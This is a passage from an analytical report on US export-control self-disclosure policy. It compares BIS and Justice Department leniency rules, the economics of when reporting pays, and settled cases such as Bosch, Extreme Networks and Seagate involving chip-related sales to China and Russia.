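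Waiting until the last day would be risky, however. Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Releases First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) quotes the exception as requiring the company to report "as soon as reasonably practicable but no later than 120 days" after the internal report. If the legal department had the main facts within two weeks, prosecutors could decide that a report in late May was too late. And if the salesperson never told the company, the 120 days would never start, so the exception probably wouldn't apply.

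BIS has no such exception. If officials opened an inquiry because of the salesperson's letter, the server maker could keep its chance of a declination and still lose its credit with BIS.

#### Aggravating circumstances

Prosecutors look at how serious the offence was, how widespread it was in the company, how much harm it did and whether the company has offended before, according to The Washington Times (2026). They can decline to prosecute despite aggravating circumstances if they think the company's report, cooperation and reforms outweigh those circumstances, but they don't have to.

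The test for repeat offenders is stricter than the one the Justice Department's Criminal Division adopted in May 2025, which counted only cases from the past five years that involved similar misconduct. Prosecutors now count any criminal case the company resolved in the past five years, and any earlier case involving similar misconduct. Supermicro's 2006 guilty plea over computer parts that reached Iran would probably count against it under the new test, but not under the old one.

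Faegre Drinker's *The New DOJ Corporate Enforcement Policy’s Application to National Security-Related Investigations* (2026) warns that a violation that looks minor and technical may seem serious to the Justice Department's National Security Division (NSD) if it involved highly sensitive technology or a foreign adversary. A sale of AI chips to a Chinese company could involve both. But these features don't rule out a declination. NSD's first under the new policy went to Bosch over its sales to Huawei, according to Fox Rothschild's *DOJ’s Corporate Enforcement Policy Is Tested and Shows Self-Disclosure Works*.

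#### The "near miss" route

A company that cooperates and reforms may still narrowly fail to qualify for a declination, either because it reported in good faith but too late or because there is an aggravating circumstance that prosecutors won't overlook. Such a company can normally expect a non-prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file no charges if the company pays and meets its obligations. The agreement lasts less than three years, and the company doesn't have to pay for an independent monitor. Prosecutors can refuse these terms if there are several aggravating circumstances or one that is particularly egregious.

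The company also gets 50–75% off the low end of the range of fines in the US Sentencing Guidelines. If the low end were $20 million, the fine would be between $5 million and $10 million. The Criminal Division's 2025 policy gave every near-miss company the full 75%, so the new policy gives prosecutors more discretion. Companies that don't qualify for this route can get at most 50% off.

This discount may be hard to apply in export cases because the guidelines' formula for corporate fines generally doesn't cover violations of the export statute. Prosecutors and the company would then have to negotiate both the starting fine and the size of the discount.

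#### How this differs from NSD's old policy

Until March 2026, NSD had its own policy for export and sanctions cases, under which a company that reported its own violation, cooperated and reformed could normally expect a non-prosecution agreement. Such a company can now expect a declination, according to Steptoe's *DOJ Confirms New Corporate Enforcement Policy Applies to Export Control and Sanctions*. Declinations were rare under the old policy. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that NSD issued only its second in spring 2025, to a NASA contractor.

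A company avoids charges with either a declination or a non-prosecution agreement, but a declination leaves it better off. A non-prosecution agreement imposes continuing obligations, and prosecutors can charge the company if it breaks them. Since 2024, BIS has also been able to count such agreements as criminal history when it sets penalties, and under the March 2026 policy they can count against a company that later seeks a declination.

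### The trap between the two agencies

The server maker has to decide where to report before it knows what its sales team knew. The two agencies' rules differ in several ways that affect this choice:

| | BIS | Justice Department |
|---|---|---|
| **Too late if** | A US agency has heard from another source and opened an inquiry | The Department already knows, or the misconduct is about to come out |
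| **Time allowed** | First notice as soon as possible, full account 180 days later | "Reasonably prompt", with no fixed number of days |
| **If a whistleblower reports first** | No exception | Up to 120 days from the employee's internal report |
| **Main reward** | Half the upper limit on the base penalty | No charges against the company |

If the company believes the sale was an honest mistake, it may prefer to tell only BIS. But BIS can refer any case to the Justice Department, including one the company reported itself. Prosecutors would then receive the company's certified account, with names and internal documents attached, and the company could no longer be the first to tell them. BIS would tell them that the company had come forward, but prosecutors generally give no credit for a report made only to a regulator.

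The March 2026 policy softens this a little. DLA Piper quotes it as saying that a good-faith report to a regulator "may qualify if appropriate under the circumstances". The server maker might be able to argue that it had no sign of a crime when it went to BIS and told NSD as soon as it found one. But prosecutors decide whether the report qualifies, so the company can't count on that argument succeeding.

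Reporting to NSD has a different drawback. NSD asks for reports of potential criminal violations, so by sending one the server maker concedes that somebody may have acted wilfully. Wilfulness is also one of the main factors that make a BIS case egregious, and that finding would double the limit on the company's base penalty from $5 million to $10 million. A company that reports can still deny intent, as Bosch did.

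A company that tells only NSD gets no credit from BIS, which counts only information that reaches its own enforcement office. If NSD opened an investigation first, BIS might also question whether a later report to BIS was still voluntary. The company could argue that the government had heard about the sale only from the company itself, but section 764.5 doesn't clearly address that situation.

A company that sees signs of wilfulness is safest reporting to BIS and the Justice Department on the same day, without waiting until its full account for BIS is ready. In the whistleblower example, if the server maker notified BIS ten days after the salesperson's internal report, its full account would be due on day 190, but the deadline for using the Justice Department's exception would be day 120.

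A company that reports a violation to both BIS and prosecutors may face conflicting demands. BIS expects a thorough internal review within 180 days, while prosecutors may ask the company to postpone interviews with suspects. BIS can extend its deadline if that serves the government's interests, so the conflict is probably manageable as long as each agency knows about the other's investigation.

If the evidence points clearly to a clerical error, reporting only to BIS is reasonable. If someone forged an end-user statement, the company should tell both BIS and the Justice Department. The hardest cases fall in between, where a salesperson ignored an odd address or a manager asked no questions. The company could spend months finding out what the employee knew, and by then its report might no longer be prompt.

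### Employees and executives

The Justice Department's policy protects only companies, as A&O Shearman's *U.S. DOJ releases new uniform corporate enforcement policy* notes. Prosecutors can decline to charge a server maker that reports its own violation and still charge the salesperson who knew the buyer's parent company was in Shenzhen.

In effect, a company earns leniency partly by providing evidence against its own staff, and this is deliberate. In DOJ's *Department of Justice Releases First-Ever Corporate Enforcement Policy for All Criminal Cases*, Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche said the incentives were there "so that we may hold accountable the individual wrongdoers". To get full credit, a company must give prosecutors all the relevant facts about the people involved, according to Faegre Drinker's *The Department of Justice Introduces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*.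 BIS also requires those people's names and addresses.

Voluntary self-disclosure works best when the wrongdoer is a junior employee. If the wrongdoer is an executive, the people who decide whether to report may include someone who would go to prison as a result. Supermicro's compliance staff, for example, could not have made a disclosure to BIS without senior management's authorisation.

Staff who can't persuade their managers to report a violation can still send BIS a confidential tip. If BIS then opens an inquiry before the company reports the violation, the company can no longer earn credit from BIS for reporting it.

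## When it pays a company to report

A company that discovers its own violation has to choose between a smaller penalty that it can be fairly sure of and a larger one that it may never have to pay. Suppose it cares only about the average cost, so that a 20% chance of losing $100 million is as bad as losing $20 million for certain. Economists call such a company risk-neutral. It should report when:

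reduced penalty + cost of reporting < chance of detection × full penalty

The chance of detection is the company's own estimate of how likely officials are to find the violation if the company doesn't report it. Two companies with identical violations may estimate this chance differently, so they can reasonably make different choices about reporting.

### A $100 million sale

For an ordinary violation, BIS's upper limit on the base penalty is half the value of the sale if the company reported it and the full value if it didn't. Suppose that BIS always charges the limit and that reporting costs nothing. If F is the full penalty and p is the chance of detection, the company should report when:

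½ × F < p × F, which means p > ½

If reporting a violation cuts the fine by 50%, a company can expect to pay less by reporting only if it thinks officials are more likely than not to find the violation on their own. The size of the sale makes no difference, because the full fine appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out.

Suppose a company makes a $100 million sale that officials have a 20% chance of discovering. Reporting the sale costs the company $50 million. Staying silent costs $100 million if officials discover it, or $20 million on average, so the company saves an average of $30 million by not reporting.

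If a company deliberately kept quiet about a significant violation, BIS also counts that against it. If silence doubled the penalty to $200 million, the legal maximum for this sale, the break-even chance of detection would fall to 50 ÷ 200 = 25%. The company in the example would still keep quiet, because silence would cost it $40 million on average. A company that put its chance of detection at 30% would report.

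| Assumption | Cost of reporting | Cost if officials find out | Break-even chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-price penalty and no other costs | $50 million | $100 million | 50% |
| Reporting also takes $5 million of legal and audit work | $55 million | $100 million | 55% |
| Silence doubles the penalty | $50 million | $200 million | 25% |
| BIS fines only one in ten companies that report | $5 million on average | $100 million | 5% |

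The last row is realistic for small mistakes, because BIS closes most disclosures without a fine, but much less realistic for a $100 million sale of AI chips to China. In practice, the discount is largest for the least serious violations, so most disclosures would probably be minor even if companies also knew of serious violations.

### Prison, whistleblowers and lost sales

A company that discloses a violation has to pay lawyers and auditors whether or not BIS fines it. In the Federal Register's *Voluntary Self-Disclosure of Antiboycott Violations* (2026), BIS estimates that disclosures under related rules on foreign boycotts take 10 to 600 hours each. At an assumed $1,000 an hour, the longest would cost $600,000, which is little compared with a $50 million penalty but could easily exceed the fine for a small mistake. In Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Disclosure Policy Changes Viewed as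 Helpful but Questions Remain* (2024), the trade lawyer Reid Whitten says that the cost of reviewing five years of exports may deter some businesses from talking to BIS. In January 2024, BIS stopped expecting that review for minor violations.

The risk of prosecution can make reporting more or less worthwhile. Suppose somebody made the $100 million sale knowing it was illegal, and the company earned $20 million from it. BIS would probably treat the case as egregious, which would cap its penalty at $100 million if the company reported and $200 million if it didn't. If the company reported and prosecutors declined to charge it, it would also give up its profit, for a total of $120 million. If prosecutors found the sale themselves, a court could take the profit and, under general federal sentencing law, add a fine of twice that amount, for a total of $260 million. Reporting would therefore break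 even if the chance of being caught were 120 ÷ 260, or about 46%.

The fine therefore hardly changes the decision. A conviction matters more because the company can lose its export privileges. If that meant losing another $500 million in future profits, the break-even chance would fall to 120 ÷ 760, or about 16%.

But a company that reports what it thinks is a civil violation may also alert prosecutors who would otherwise never have heard of it. Jonathan Poling, who used to work on export cases at NSD, told Export Compliance Daily that the risk of misjudging which violations are minor was "too great". The new Justice Department policy should reduce this fear a little. Fagell, Sandberg-Zakian and Van (2026), in *DOJ's Superseding Policy Muddies Trade Crime Disclosures*, note that NSD had long offered less leniency for self-disclosure because it regarded export and sanctions offences as uniquely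 serious.

Managers don't always want what is best for the company. If the chance of detection were 60%, the company in the criminal example would save money by reporting, because $120 million is less than 60% of $260 million. But an executive who had knowingly approved the sale would have a reason not to report, because reporting would raise the chance of a criminal investigation from 60% to nearly 100%. The economists Angelucci and Han observe that corporate reporting schemes often protect the employees involved as well as the company, but the Justice Department's policy on export crimes doesn't protect employees. Innocent directors have more reason to report, because helping to hide a crime could implicate them in it.

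Whistleblowers make silence riskier. If ten employees know about a violation and each has an independent 5% chance of telling officials, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

With 20 employees it is 64%. A large company is therefore less likely to keep a secret than a small one. *Export Controls Experts Comment on Enhancements to Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policies* (Levin, Houle and Onwuchekwa-Banogu) advises companies to consider that banks and competitors may report them too. The risk of being reported also encourages companies to report quickly, because they can lose credit for disclosing if someone else tips off the authorities.

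A company that reports an illegal sale will probably lose future sales to that customer. If it stays silent, it can keep selling, but every further illegal delivery is a new violation and another chance for somebody to notice. Servicing goods that the company knows were exported illegally is also a violation. Vinson & Elkins' *BIS Streamlines Voluntary Self-Disclosure Requirements* says that many companies routinely report even trivial mistakes, partly to avoid problems with this rule later.

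Companies also differ in how much they can afford to lose. If a $100 million penalty would bankrupt a company, it may prefer to pay a certain $50 million, even if the chance of detection is well below 50%. But a shell company with only $2 million can't lose more than that, so halving a $100 million penalty gives it no reason to report.

### How big the discount should be

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out what the penalty for those who report should be. If s is the penalty for those who stay silent, p is the chance of detection and r is the penalty for those who report, the best choice in their basic model is:

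r = p × s

With a full penalty of $100 million and a 20% chance of detection, a company that reports should pay $20 million.

This discount doesn't weaken deterrence. Before making an illegal sale, a company expects to lose $20 million whether it plans to report the sale or hide it. A sale that would earn $15 million is therefore still unprofitable on average, and one that would earn $25 million is still profitable. The discount saves officials money because they don't have to investigate the companies that come forward. Companies that dislike risk also benefit, because they can pay a known amount instead of risking a larger penalty.

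The required discount is 1 − p, where p is the chance of detection, so a 20% chance requires an 80% discount. BIS's 50% discount would be right only if officials found half of all violations. If exporters faced the same chance of detection as chip smugglers, about 5% to 25% by the rough estimate given earlier, the discount would have to be 75% to 95%. Established exporters probably face a higher chance, because they keep better records and employ more potential witnesses. Kaplow and Shavell thought that discounts in many areas of law were too small to persuade people to report.

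Officials can also encourage reporting by raising the penalty for companies that don't report their violations, as BIS did in 2023. In the basic model, they should threaten these companies with the largest penalty available. They still have to investigate, because a company that sees no chance of being caught won't report if it has to pay any penalty.

The calculation changes if reports are expensive to process. If c is the cost of an investigation and d is the cost of handling a case and collecting the penalty, the government saves this much on each violation:

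(p × c) − (1 − p) × d

Suppose again that the chance of detection is 20%. If a case costs $1 million to investigate and $50,000 to handle, a self-report saves the government $160,000 on average. If the case is a paperwork error that costs $10,000 to investigate and $5,000 to handle, a self-report costs the government an extra $2,000 on average. Many trivial reports can therefore leave BIS with less time for serious cases.

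Later economists found other benefits of self-reporting. Robert Innes, in *Remediation and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement* (1999), pointed out that violators who report can repair the damage at once, while those who stay silent may repair it only if officials find them. In the chip trade, an early report might let officials stop the next shipment or find servers still in a Malaysian warehouse. It would help much less with servers already running in Shenzhen. Innes also argued in 2001 that people who plan to report don't waste money hiding what they did.

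But too much leniency can encourage violations. If the penalty for reporting in the example were $10 million instead of $20 million, a company could make an illegal sale that earned $15 million, report it and keep $5 million. Massimo Motta and Michele Polo found a similar problem with cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree to fix prices, in *Leniency Programs and Cartel Prosecution* (2003). Reduced fines make it cheaper to join a cartel, although leniency may still be worthwhile if the authorities have few resources.

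Kaplow and Shavell's basic model also assumes that a company knows what it has done. In *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994), Jennifer Arlen pointed out that a company that polices its employees may uncover evidence that makes its own punishment more likely. If the reward for reporting is too small, the company may prefer not to look for violations.

### Evidence from pollution and price-fixing

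Researchers have studied self-reporting much more in environmental law than in export control. Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced fines for companies that find, promptly disclose and correct their own violations. It waives the punitive part of the fine if the company found the violation through systematic checks, and cuts that part by 75% if the company found it some other way. The EPA can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rules. By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 sites.

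Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico's *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) compared these disclosures with violations the EPA had found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were typically relatively minor and more likely to concern paperwork. Companies may have been hiding their serious violations, or their audits may have picked up small errors that inspectors ignore. In either case, a discount larger than BIS's mostly led companies to disclose small violations.

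Two other studies suggest that inspections make companies more willing to report. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in *Coerced Confessions* (2008) that industrial sites were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced certain kinds of enforcement. Sarah Stafford's *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (2007) found that hazardous-waste sites were more likely to disclose if the EPA inspected them often, and that sites that disclosed then faced fewer inspections. Fewer inspections could be a sensible reward for honesty, but they also mean a company might report a small violation to distract inspectors from a larger one.

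A later study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators were therefore probably right, on average, to inspect them less. But these companies chose to disclose, so they may have been planning to improve anyway.

A much stronger incentive can increase reporting, as cartel law shows. In 1993, the Justice Department began guaranteeing immunity from prosecution to the first qualifying cartel member to report before an investigation, and to its employees who cooperated. Applications for immunity rose from about one a year to more than one a month.

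Nathan Miller studied 20 years of US cartel cases in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009). The number of cartels discovered rose soon after the 1993 change in leniency policy and later fell below its old level, which is what you would expect if leniency exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones. Using a mathematical model, Miller estimated that leniency increased the detection rate by 62% and reduced the rate at which new cartels formed by 59%. These estimates are indirect because nobody can count undiscovered cartels, and the same problem applies to chip smuggling.

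European evidence is weaker. In a 2009 study of the European Union's first leniency programme, Steffen Brenner found that investigations became about a year and a half shorter but found no clear sign that cartels became less stable.

Cartel leniency works largely because each member fears that another will confess first. A company that made an illegal export on its own has no partner who could confess, although an employee or competitor might still report it. A chip-smuggling scheme is more like a cartel, since buyers, brokers and freight companies may all know about it. But many of the people involved live outside the reach of American prosecutors, so they have less to fear from another member's confession.

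### What companies report to BIS

BIS received nearly 500 self-disclosures in both fiscal year 2022 and fiscal year 2023, according to a speech by Matthew Axelrod, then its head of enforcement, that BIS (2024) published. BIS's formal paperwork estimates vary much more:

- BIS's *Voluntary Self-Disclosure of Violations of the Export Administration Regulations* gave a figure of 488 a year in 2020.
- BIS's *Voluntary Self-Disclosure of Violations of the EAR* gave a figure of 180 in 2023.
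- BIS's *Reporting of Violations of the Export Administration Regulations* (2026) gives a figure of 660.

These estimates don't establish a trend. The 2023 figure is far below the number of disclosures BIS said it was receiving, and the 2026 figure includes tips about other people's violations.

Most disclosures concern small matters. McGuireWoods' *BIS Continues Enforcement Policy Ramp Up* (2024) describes minor or technical violations as the "overwhelming majority". According to BIS, 55% of the disclosures it resolved in fiscal year 2005 involved no violation, and 42% ended in a warning letter. In 2006, no disclosure led to a penalty. Don Pearce, a former BIS agent, told Export Compliance Daily in 2024 that the vast majority still ended in warning letters.

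More recent figures are consistent with this. The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 53 civil enforcement actions and sent 455 warning letters in fiscal year 2025. If companies were still making about 500 disclosures a year, only about one in nine would have led to a civil action, even if all 53 actions had begun with a disclosure.

BIS has tried to get companies to disclose more of their serious violations. In June 2022, it introduced a fast track for minor disclosures, but by April 2023 it had seen no "material change up or down" in the total, according to the trade newsletter WTTL. It then announced that it would count a company's deliberate failure to disclose against it, a policy it wrote into its regulations in 2024. Axelrod later said that disclosures of potentially serious violations had risen by nearly 80% in fiscal year 2023, and that industry tips from April to December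 2023 were up 33% from the same months of 2022.

Axelrod credited the new policies, but other causes are at least as plausible. The fiscal year was already half over when BIS announced its policy on nondisclosure. The United States had introduced sweeping new controls on Russia in 2022 and on chips for China that October, which gave companies many more ways to commit a serious violation. In April 2023, BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million for sales to Huawei, which may have frightened other companies into reporting. BIS also decided which disclosures were serious, and Axelrod didn't say how many there were, so the 80% increase could be a rise from only 10 to 18.

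Tougher treatment of companies that report could reverse any progress. The law firm Troutman warns that companies may be more inclined to handle violations internally if BIS penalises disclosures more aggressively. In the $100 million example, if BIS fined half of the companies that reported instead of one in ten, the chance of detection at which reporting breaks even would rise from 5% to 25%.

### Who would report an illegal chip sale?

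Professional smugglers have almost no reason to report. A smuggler who confessed would lose the business and might go to prison, and a discount on a corporate fine wouldn't make up for that.

Self-disclosure should work better for established companies that made mistakes. They have reputations to protect, expect to need BIS's permission for future exports, and have many employees who could expose them. Pearce said he didn't know many large organisations that would "roll the dice" and stay silent. Bosch, which reported its own sales to Huawei, fits this description. Its American export-control team had only two people. According to BIS, Bosch missed warnings in other companies' questions about the foreign direct product rule (Holland & Knight, 2026).

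AI chips make the decision to report harder even for these companies. BIS's penalty limits rise with the value of the sale, so violations involving expensive chips can bring large penalties. A $100 million sale of chips to China is also unlikely to end in a warning letter. A company that routinely reports paperwork errors may therefore hesitate to report its most serious violation.

In many smuggling schemes, the seller may have no violation to report, because the buyer deceived it. It could help most by telling BIS about a suspicious customer, but the credit BIS gives for such tips may be worth little. Suppose the seller thinks it has a 5% chance of someday facing a $20 million penalty, and that the tip would reduce that penalty by a quarter. The credit is then worth 5% × $20 million × 25%, or $250,000.

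Losing the customer could cost the seller much more than the credit is worth. At an assumed profit margin of 5%, Supermicro would have earned $125 million on Company-1's $2.5 billion of orders, or 500 times the credit. A seller that has already stopped supplying a customer loses much less by sending a tip, although BIS may then ask why the seller filled the earlier orders.

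## What reporting was worth in settled cases

Companies have settled several large export cases since 2023, and the published terms give some idea of what reporting is worth. The cases involve motion sensors, disk drives, silicon wafers, thermal cameras, network equipment, chip-design software and equipment for chip factories, but not AI chips. BIS would still apply the same penalty guidelines to a seller of AI chips, and the buyers in several cases were Huawei or its manufacturer, SMIC.

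### How Bosch broke the rules

Between September 2020 and September 2024, the German engineering group Bosch sold Huawei $72,369,361 of sensors and software without licences. BIS's *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026) counts 109 violations. In 103, the subsidiary Bosch Sensortec sold tiny sensors that detect motion or pressure in phones and cars. In the other six, another subsidiary, ETAS, sold security software for cars. All the products were "EAR99", the least sensitive class of goods under US export rules. Goods in this class usually need a licence only if the buyer, destination or use is restricted.

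In August 2020, BIS expanded the foreign direct product rule for Huawei. Bosch made most of the sensors in Germany on machines from a non-American supplier, but the rule now applied because those machines were a product of American technology.

Eight days after the change, a compliance employee in Germany told Bosch Sensortec's managers by email that products with less than 25% American content generally needed no licence. The employee had confused the foreign direct product rule, which depends on how a product is made, with the 25% limit on American content. ETAS also received wrong advice, that the rule covered physical goods but not software.

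The original error looks honest, but Bosch then missed a series of warnings:

- In September 2020, a company that assembled and tested chips for Bosch wrote that its equipment probably brought the products under the rule. Bosch Sensortec sent a general assurance that it was complying. The company replied that this didn't address the new rule, and nobody at Bosch followed up.
- In the same month, Bosch's own compliance staff in the United States asked how the sensors were made. A senior manager replied that the rule didn't affect them and that the team had no time to spare during the global chip shortage. BIS thinks that proper answers would probably have exposed the problem.
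- In February 2021, the supplier of the German factory's machines asked Bosch to certify that nothing made on them would go to Huawei. A compliance employee correctly advised the factory to sign only if that was true. The senior manager then sent the factory the mistaken email from August 2020, and the factory signed.
- In May 2023, an employee passed on correct advice that another part of Bosch had received. The subsidiary's managing director told the senior manager to "make sure that answers here are controlled by you".
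- In June 2023, a potential supplier explained the rule and mentioned that BIS had just fined Seagate $300 million for sales to Huawei. The managing director concluded that the company would not be a suitable supplier.

Bosch had even set up an internal block on orders from Huawei, but compliance staff kept releasing the orders because of the same email.

When Bosch finally recognised the problem, it stopped the sales, hired outside lawyers and reported to BIS and NSD before its investigation was complete. Debevoise & Plimpton's *Bosch Declination Offers First Look at National Security Division's Application* (2026) stresses that Bosch earned credit with prosecutors because it reported to NSD as well as BIS. NSD declined to prosecute. An earlier declination, for the chemicals supplier MilliporeSigma in 2024, involved a rogue employee and no apparent profit for the company. Bosch had sold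 to Huawei for four years and profited, so its case is a better guide to what an ordinary exporter can expect.

### What Bosch paid

BIS set the penalty at $36,184,680, exactly half the value of the sales. Half the value is the upper limit on the base penalty for a violation that the company reported itself and that BIS doesn't consider egregious. In *DOJ's National Security Division Announces First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026), Crowell & Moring infers from the amount that BIS put the case in this category.

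The Justice Department also made Bosch give up its pre-tax profit of $11,430,098, according to its letter to the company's lawyers (Department of Justice, 2026). The two sums add up to $47.6 million, but each agency gave Bosch credit for money that it paid to the other:

| | BIS | Justice Department | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount imposed | $36,184,680 | $11,430,098 | $47,614,778 |
| Credit for paying the other agency | $3,601,029 | $7,829,069 | $11,430,098 |
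| Cash to pay | $32,583,651 | $3,601,029 | $36,184,680 |

The credits canceled out the Justice Department's demand, so Bosch paid the same total as if BIS had fined it and prosecutors had asked for nothing.

That total is 3.2 times the profit, so Bosch lost about $24.8 million on its sales to Huawei, before legal costs. Bosch also added 66 people to its compliance staff. At an assumed $150,000 a year each, they would cost about $10 million a year, nearly as much as Bosch earned from four years of those sales.

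Bosch also reported under much harsher rules than those in place a few years earlier. Before September 2024, BIS capped the base penalty at $125,000 per reported violation, so the maximum for 109 violations would have been about $13.6 million.

### What silence might have cost Bosch

If Bosch had not reported the sales and BIS had found them anyway, the penalty would have depended mainly on whether BIS considered the case egregious. The table assumes BIS would have charged the upper limit of the base penalty, as it did in the actual case. The last row adds the loss of the profit and a criminal fine of twice the profit.

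| If officials had found the sales themselves | Cost to Bosch | Chance of detection at which reporting breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | $72 million | 50% |
| Egregious | $145 million | 25% |
| Egregious, with a criminal conviction | $179 million | 20% |

The rows that treat the case as egregious are quite plausible. Recklessness is one of the main tests, and a less sympathetic official could easily conclude that ignoring warnings for four years was reckless. Reporting probably helped Bosch in a way the guidelines don't state explicitly, because a company that brings its own embarrassing emails to the government is more believable when it says it made a mistake.

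The chance of detection was probably substantial. Even if Bosch had quietly stopped the sales, Huawei and Bosch's own sales staff would have wanted to know why. At least four suppliers had sent Bosch warnings or certificates about the rule, and any of them, or the employee who raised the matter in 2023, could have told BIS that the sensors were still reaching Huawei. If Bosch put the chance of detection above 50%, reporting was cheaper in every row of the table, but at 30% it was cheaper only if Bosch expected BIS to treat the case as egregious.

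Whether these penalties deter violations is less clear. Bosch's profit was about 16% of the value of its sales. A company that planned to hide similar sales would profit on average if the penalty equalled their full value and the chance of detection was below 16%. If the penalty were twice their value, the chance of detection would have to be below 8%. In BIS's *Robert Bosch GmbH (Bosch) To Pay $36 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026), David Peters, the agency's head of enforcement, called the settlement both a warning to comply and "an example of the benefits of voluntary self-disclosure". It works better as an example of those benefits than as a warning, because a company that doesn't expect to be caught has little to fear from the terms BIS gives to companies that confess.

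### Extreme Networks reported days too late

Extreme Networks, an American maker of network equipment, reported a much smaller violation but didn't get a declination. In March 2018, its Russian subsidiary bought customer contracts from another company. One of the customers was Avangard, which makes missiles for Russia's S-400 air defence system and is majority-owned by a state company under US sanctions. Employees in Russia kept supplying Avangard and recorded a different company as the customer.

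Extreme's American compliance team checked every order from Russia but missed some obvious clues. Mr. Sanctions' *Extreme Networks Settles with OFAC for $1,529,685 for Apparent Violations* (2026), a summary of the Treasury's findings, describes nine orders, seven of which gave an Avangard email address or its Moscow office as the destination. The team twice asked a distributor for the customer's website, and both times the distributor sent Avangard's. The distributor then said this had been a mistake, and Extreme approved the orders.

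A whistleblower at Extreme raised concerns in April 2022. According to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First "Near-Miss" Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026), Extreme investigated with outside lawyers and reopened the investigation a few months later when it received more allegations. In October, with that investigation still under way, a journalist contacted the company with evidence that its Russian employees might have acted deliberately. Extreme reported the matter to NSD a few days before the article appeared. Reuters published the article, according to the Washington Examiner's *US company provided tech to Russian missile-maker despite sanctions*.

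Extreme couldn't get a declination because the misconduct was about to come out anyway. In October 2026, it instead became the first company to use the policy's "near miss" route. It signed a non-prosecution agreement and agreed to pay a $487,861 fine and forfeit the same amount, about $976,000 in total. The agreement lasts three years, although the policy says such agreements should normally be shorter.

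The Treasury, which enforces sanctions, did count the report as voluntary. Its rules ask mainly whether the government already knew, and a forthcoming newspaper article doesn't change that. The Treasury considered the case egregious, partly because of the missed clues, and calculated the penalty like this:

- The legal maximum for the nine violations was $3,399,300.
- Half of that, because Extreme had reported them, was $1,699,650.
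- A further reduction of 10%, for other factors, brought the penalty to $1,529,685.

With the same 10% reduction but no credit for reporting, the penalty would have been about $3.06 million. So the report cut Extreme's Treasury penalty by about $1.5 million, even though it came too late to count with the Justice Department.

The two settlements add up to $2.5 million, but the Treasury gave Extreme credit for its criminal fine and collected only $1,041,824. Extreme paid about $2.02 million in total, more than four times the revenue from the sales.

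Extreme's delay seems to have cost it almost no money. With a declination it would have escaped the fine, but the Treasury would have had no fine to credit against its own penalty and could have collected the whole amount. Extreme would also have had to give up its profit, so it would have paid only slightly less than it did. But the delay left it with three years of obligations to cooperate, maintain its compliance programme and report to prosecutors.

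Bosch sold about 150 times as much as Extreme over a similar period, yet got a better result from prosecutors. The Justice Department attributed this to timing, but other differences may also have mattered. Extreme's employees in Russia hid the real customer, and the case involved false export filings and smuggling, whereas Bosch made its sales openly.

### Companies that reported and companies that didn't

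The table puts these two cases next to seven others. Where two agencies imposed penalties, it gives the total after credits.

| Case | Conduct | Value of the transactions | Did the company report? | Penalty | Penalty as a share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries (2024) | 74 shipments of wafers to a Chinese company on the Entity List | $17.1 million | Yes | $0.5 million | 3% |
| Integra (2024) | Transistors and similar parts to Russia | $6.7 million | Yes | $3.3 million | 49% |
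| Exyte (2026) | Factory equipment to SMIC | $2.85 million | Yes | $1.5 million | 53% |
| Teledyne FLIR (2026) | Thermal cameras to China, missing records | Unclear | Reportedly | $1 million | Unclear |
| Bosch (2026) | Sensors and software to Huawei | $72.4 million | Yes | $36.2 million | 50% |
| Extreme Networks (2026) | Network equipment to a Russian missile maker | Under $0.5 million | Yes, but too late for a declination | $2.0 million | Over 400% |
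| Seagate (2023) | Disk drives to Huawei | About $1.1 billion | No | $300 million | 27% |
| Cadence (2025) | Chip-design tools to a Chinese military university | About $45 million | No | Over $140 million | About 310% |
| Applied Materials (2026) | Chipmaking machines to SMIC | $126 million | Apparently not | $252 million | 200% |

Teledyne FLIR's penalty is hard to compare with the others because it covers several kinds of failure, including missing records, which have no sale price to measure it against. *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the company undervalued the American content of some cameras, failed to keep records that a licence required, and shipped other cameras to an address on the Entity List.

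Seagate, Cadence and Applied Materials, which did not report themselves, paid an average of about $231 million, compared with about $10 million for GlobalFoundries, Integra, Exyte and Bosch, which did.

The size of the gap depends heavily on how it is measured. Averaged across companies, the penalty was 179% of the value of the sales for the three that did not report and 39% for the four that did, or almost four-fifths lower. Total penalties divided by total sales were 54% and 42%, a difference of less than a quarter. The two measures differ mostly because of Seagate, which made nearly nine-tenths of the unreported sales and paid a fairly low share of their value in penalties.

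Seagate and Bosch both broke the foreign direct product rule by selling to Huawei, but Seagate, which didn't report its violations, paid a smaller share of the value of its sales. At Bosch's rate of 50%, Seagate would have owed about $550 million. BIS may have hesitated to demand that much from one company, and in 2023 it was still applying the old penalty caps to ordinary violations.

### Why the gap is misleading

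The cases differ in much more than whether the company reported. Cadence pleaded guilty to a criminal conspiracy, and its customer was a military university on the Entity List, while GlobalFoundries made a data-entry error. Even if GlobalFoundries had not reported its error and BIS had found it, the company very likely would not have paid 310% of the value of its wafers.

Companies are more likely to report innocent mistakes than deliberate violations, so reported cases would tend to bring smaller penalties even if BIS gave no credit for reporting.

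Bosch and Applied Materials make a fairer comparison. Both misread the rules and sold to a Chinese company on the Entity List for more than a year. Applied Materials sent most of its machines to South Korea for further assembly and testing before shipping them on to SMIC. Its trade staff thought that enough work in Korea would make a machine foreign-made, an idea that exists in customs law but not in the EAR. Applied Materials paid a penalty of 200% of the value of its sales, four times the percentage Bosch paid.

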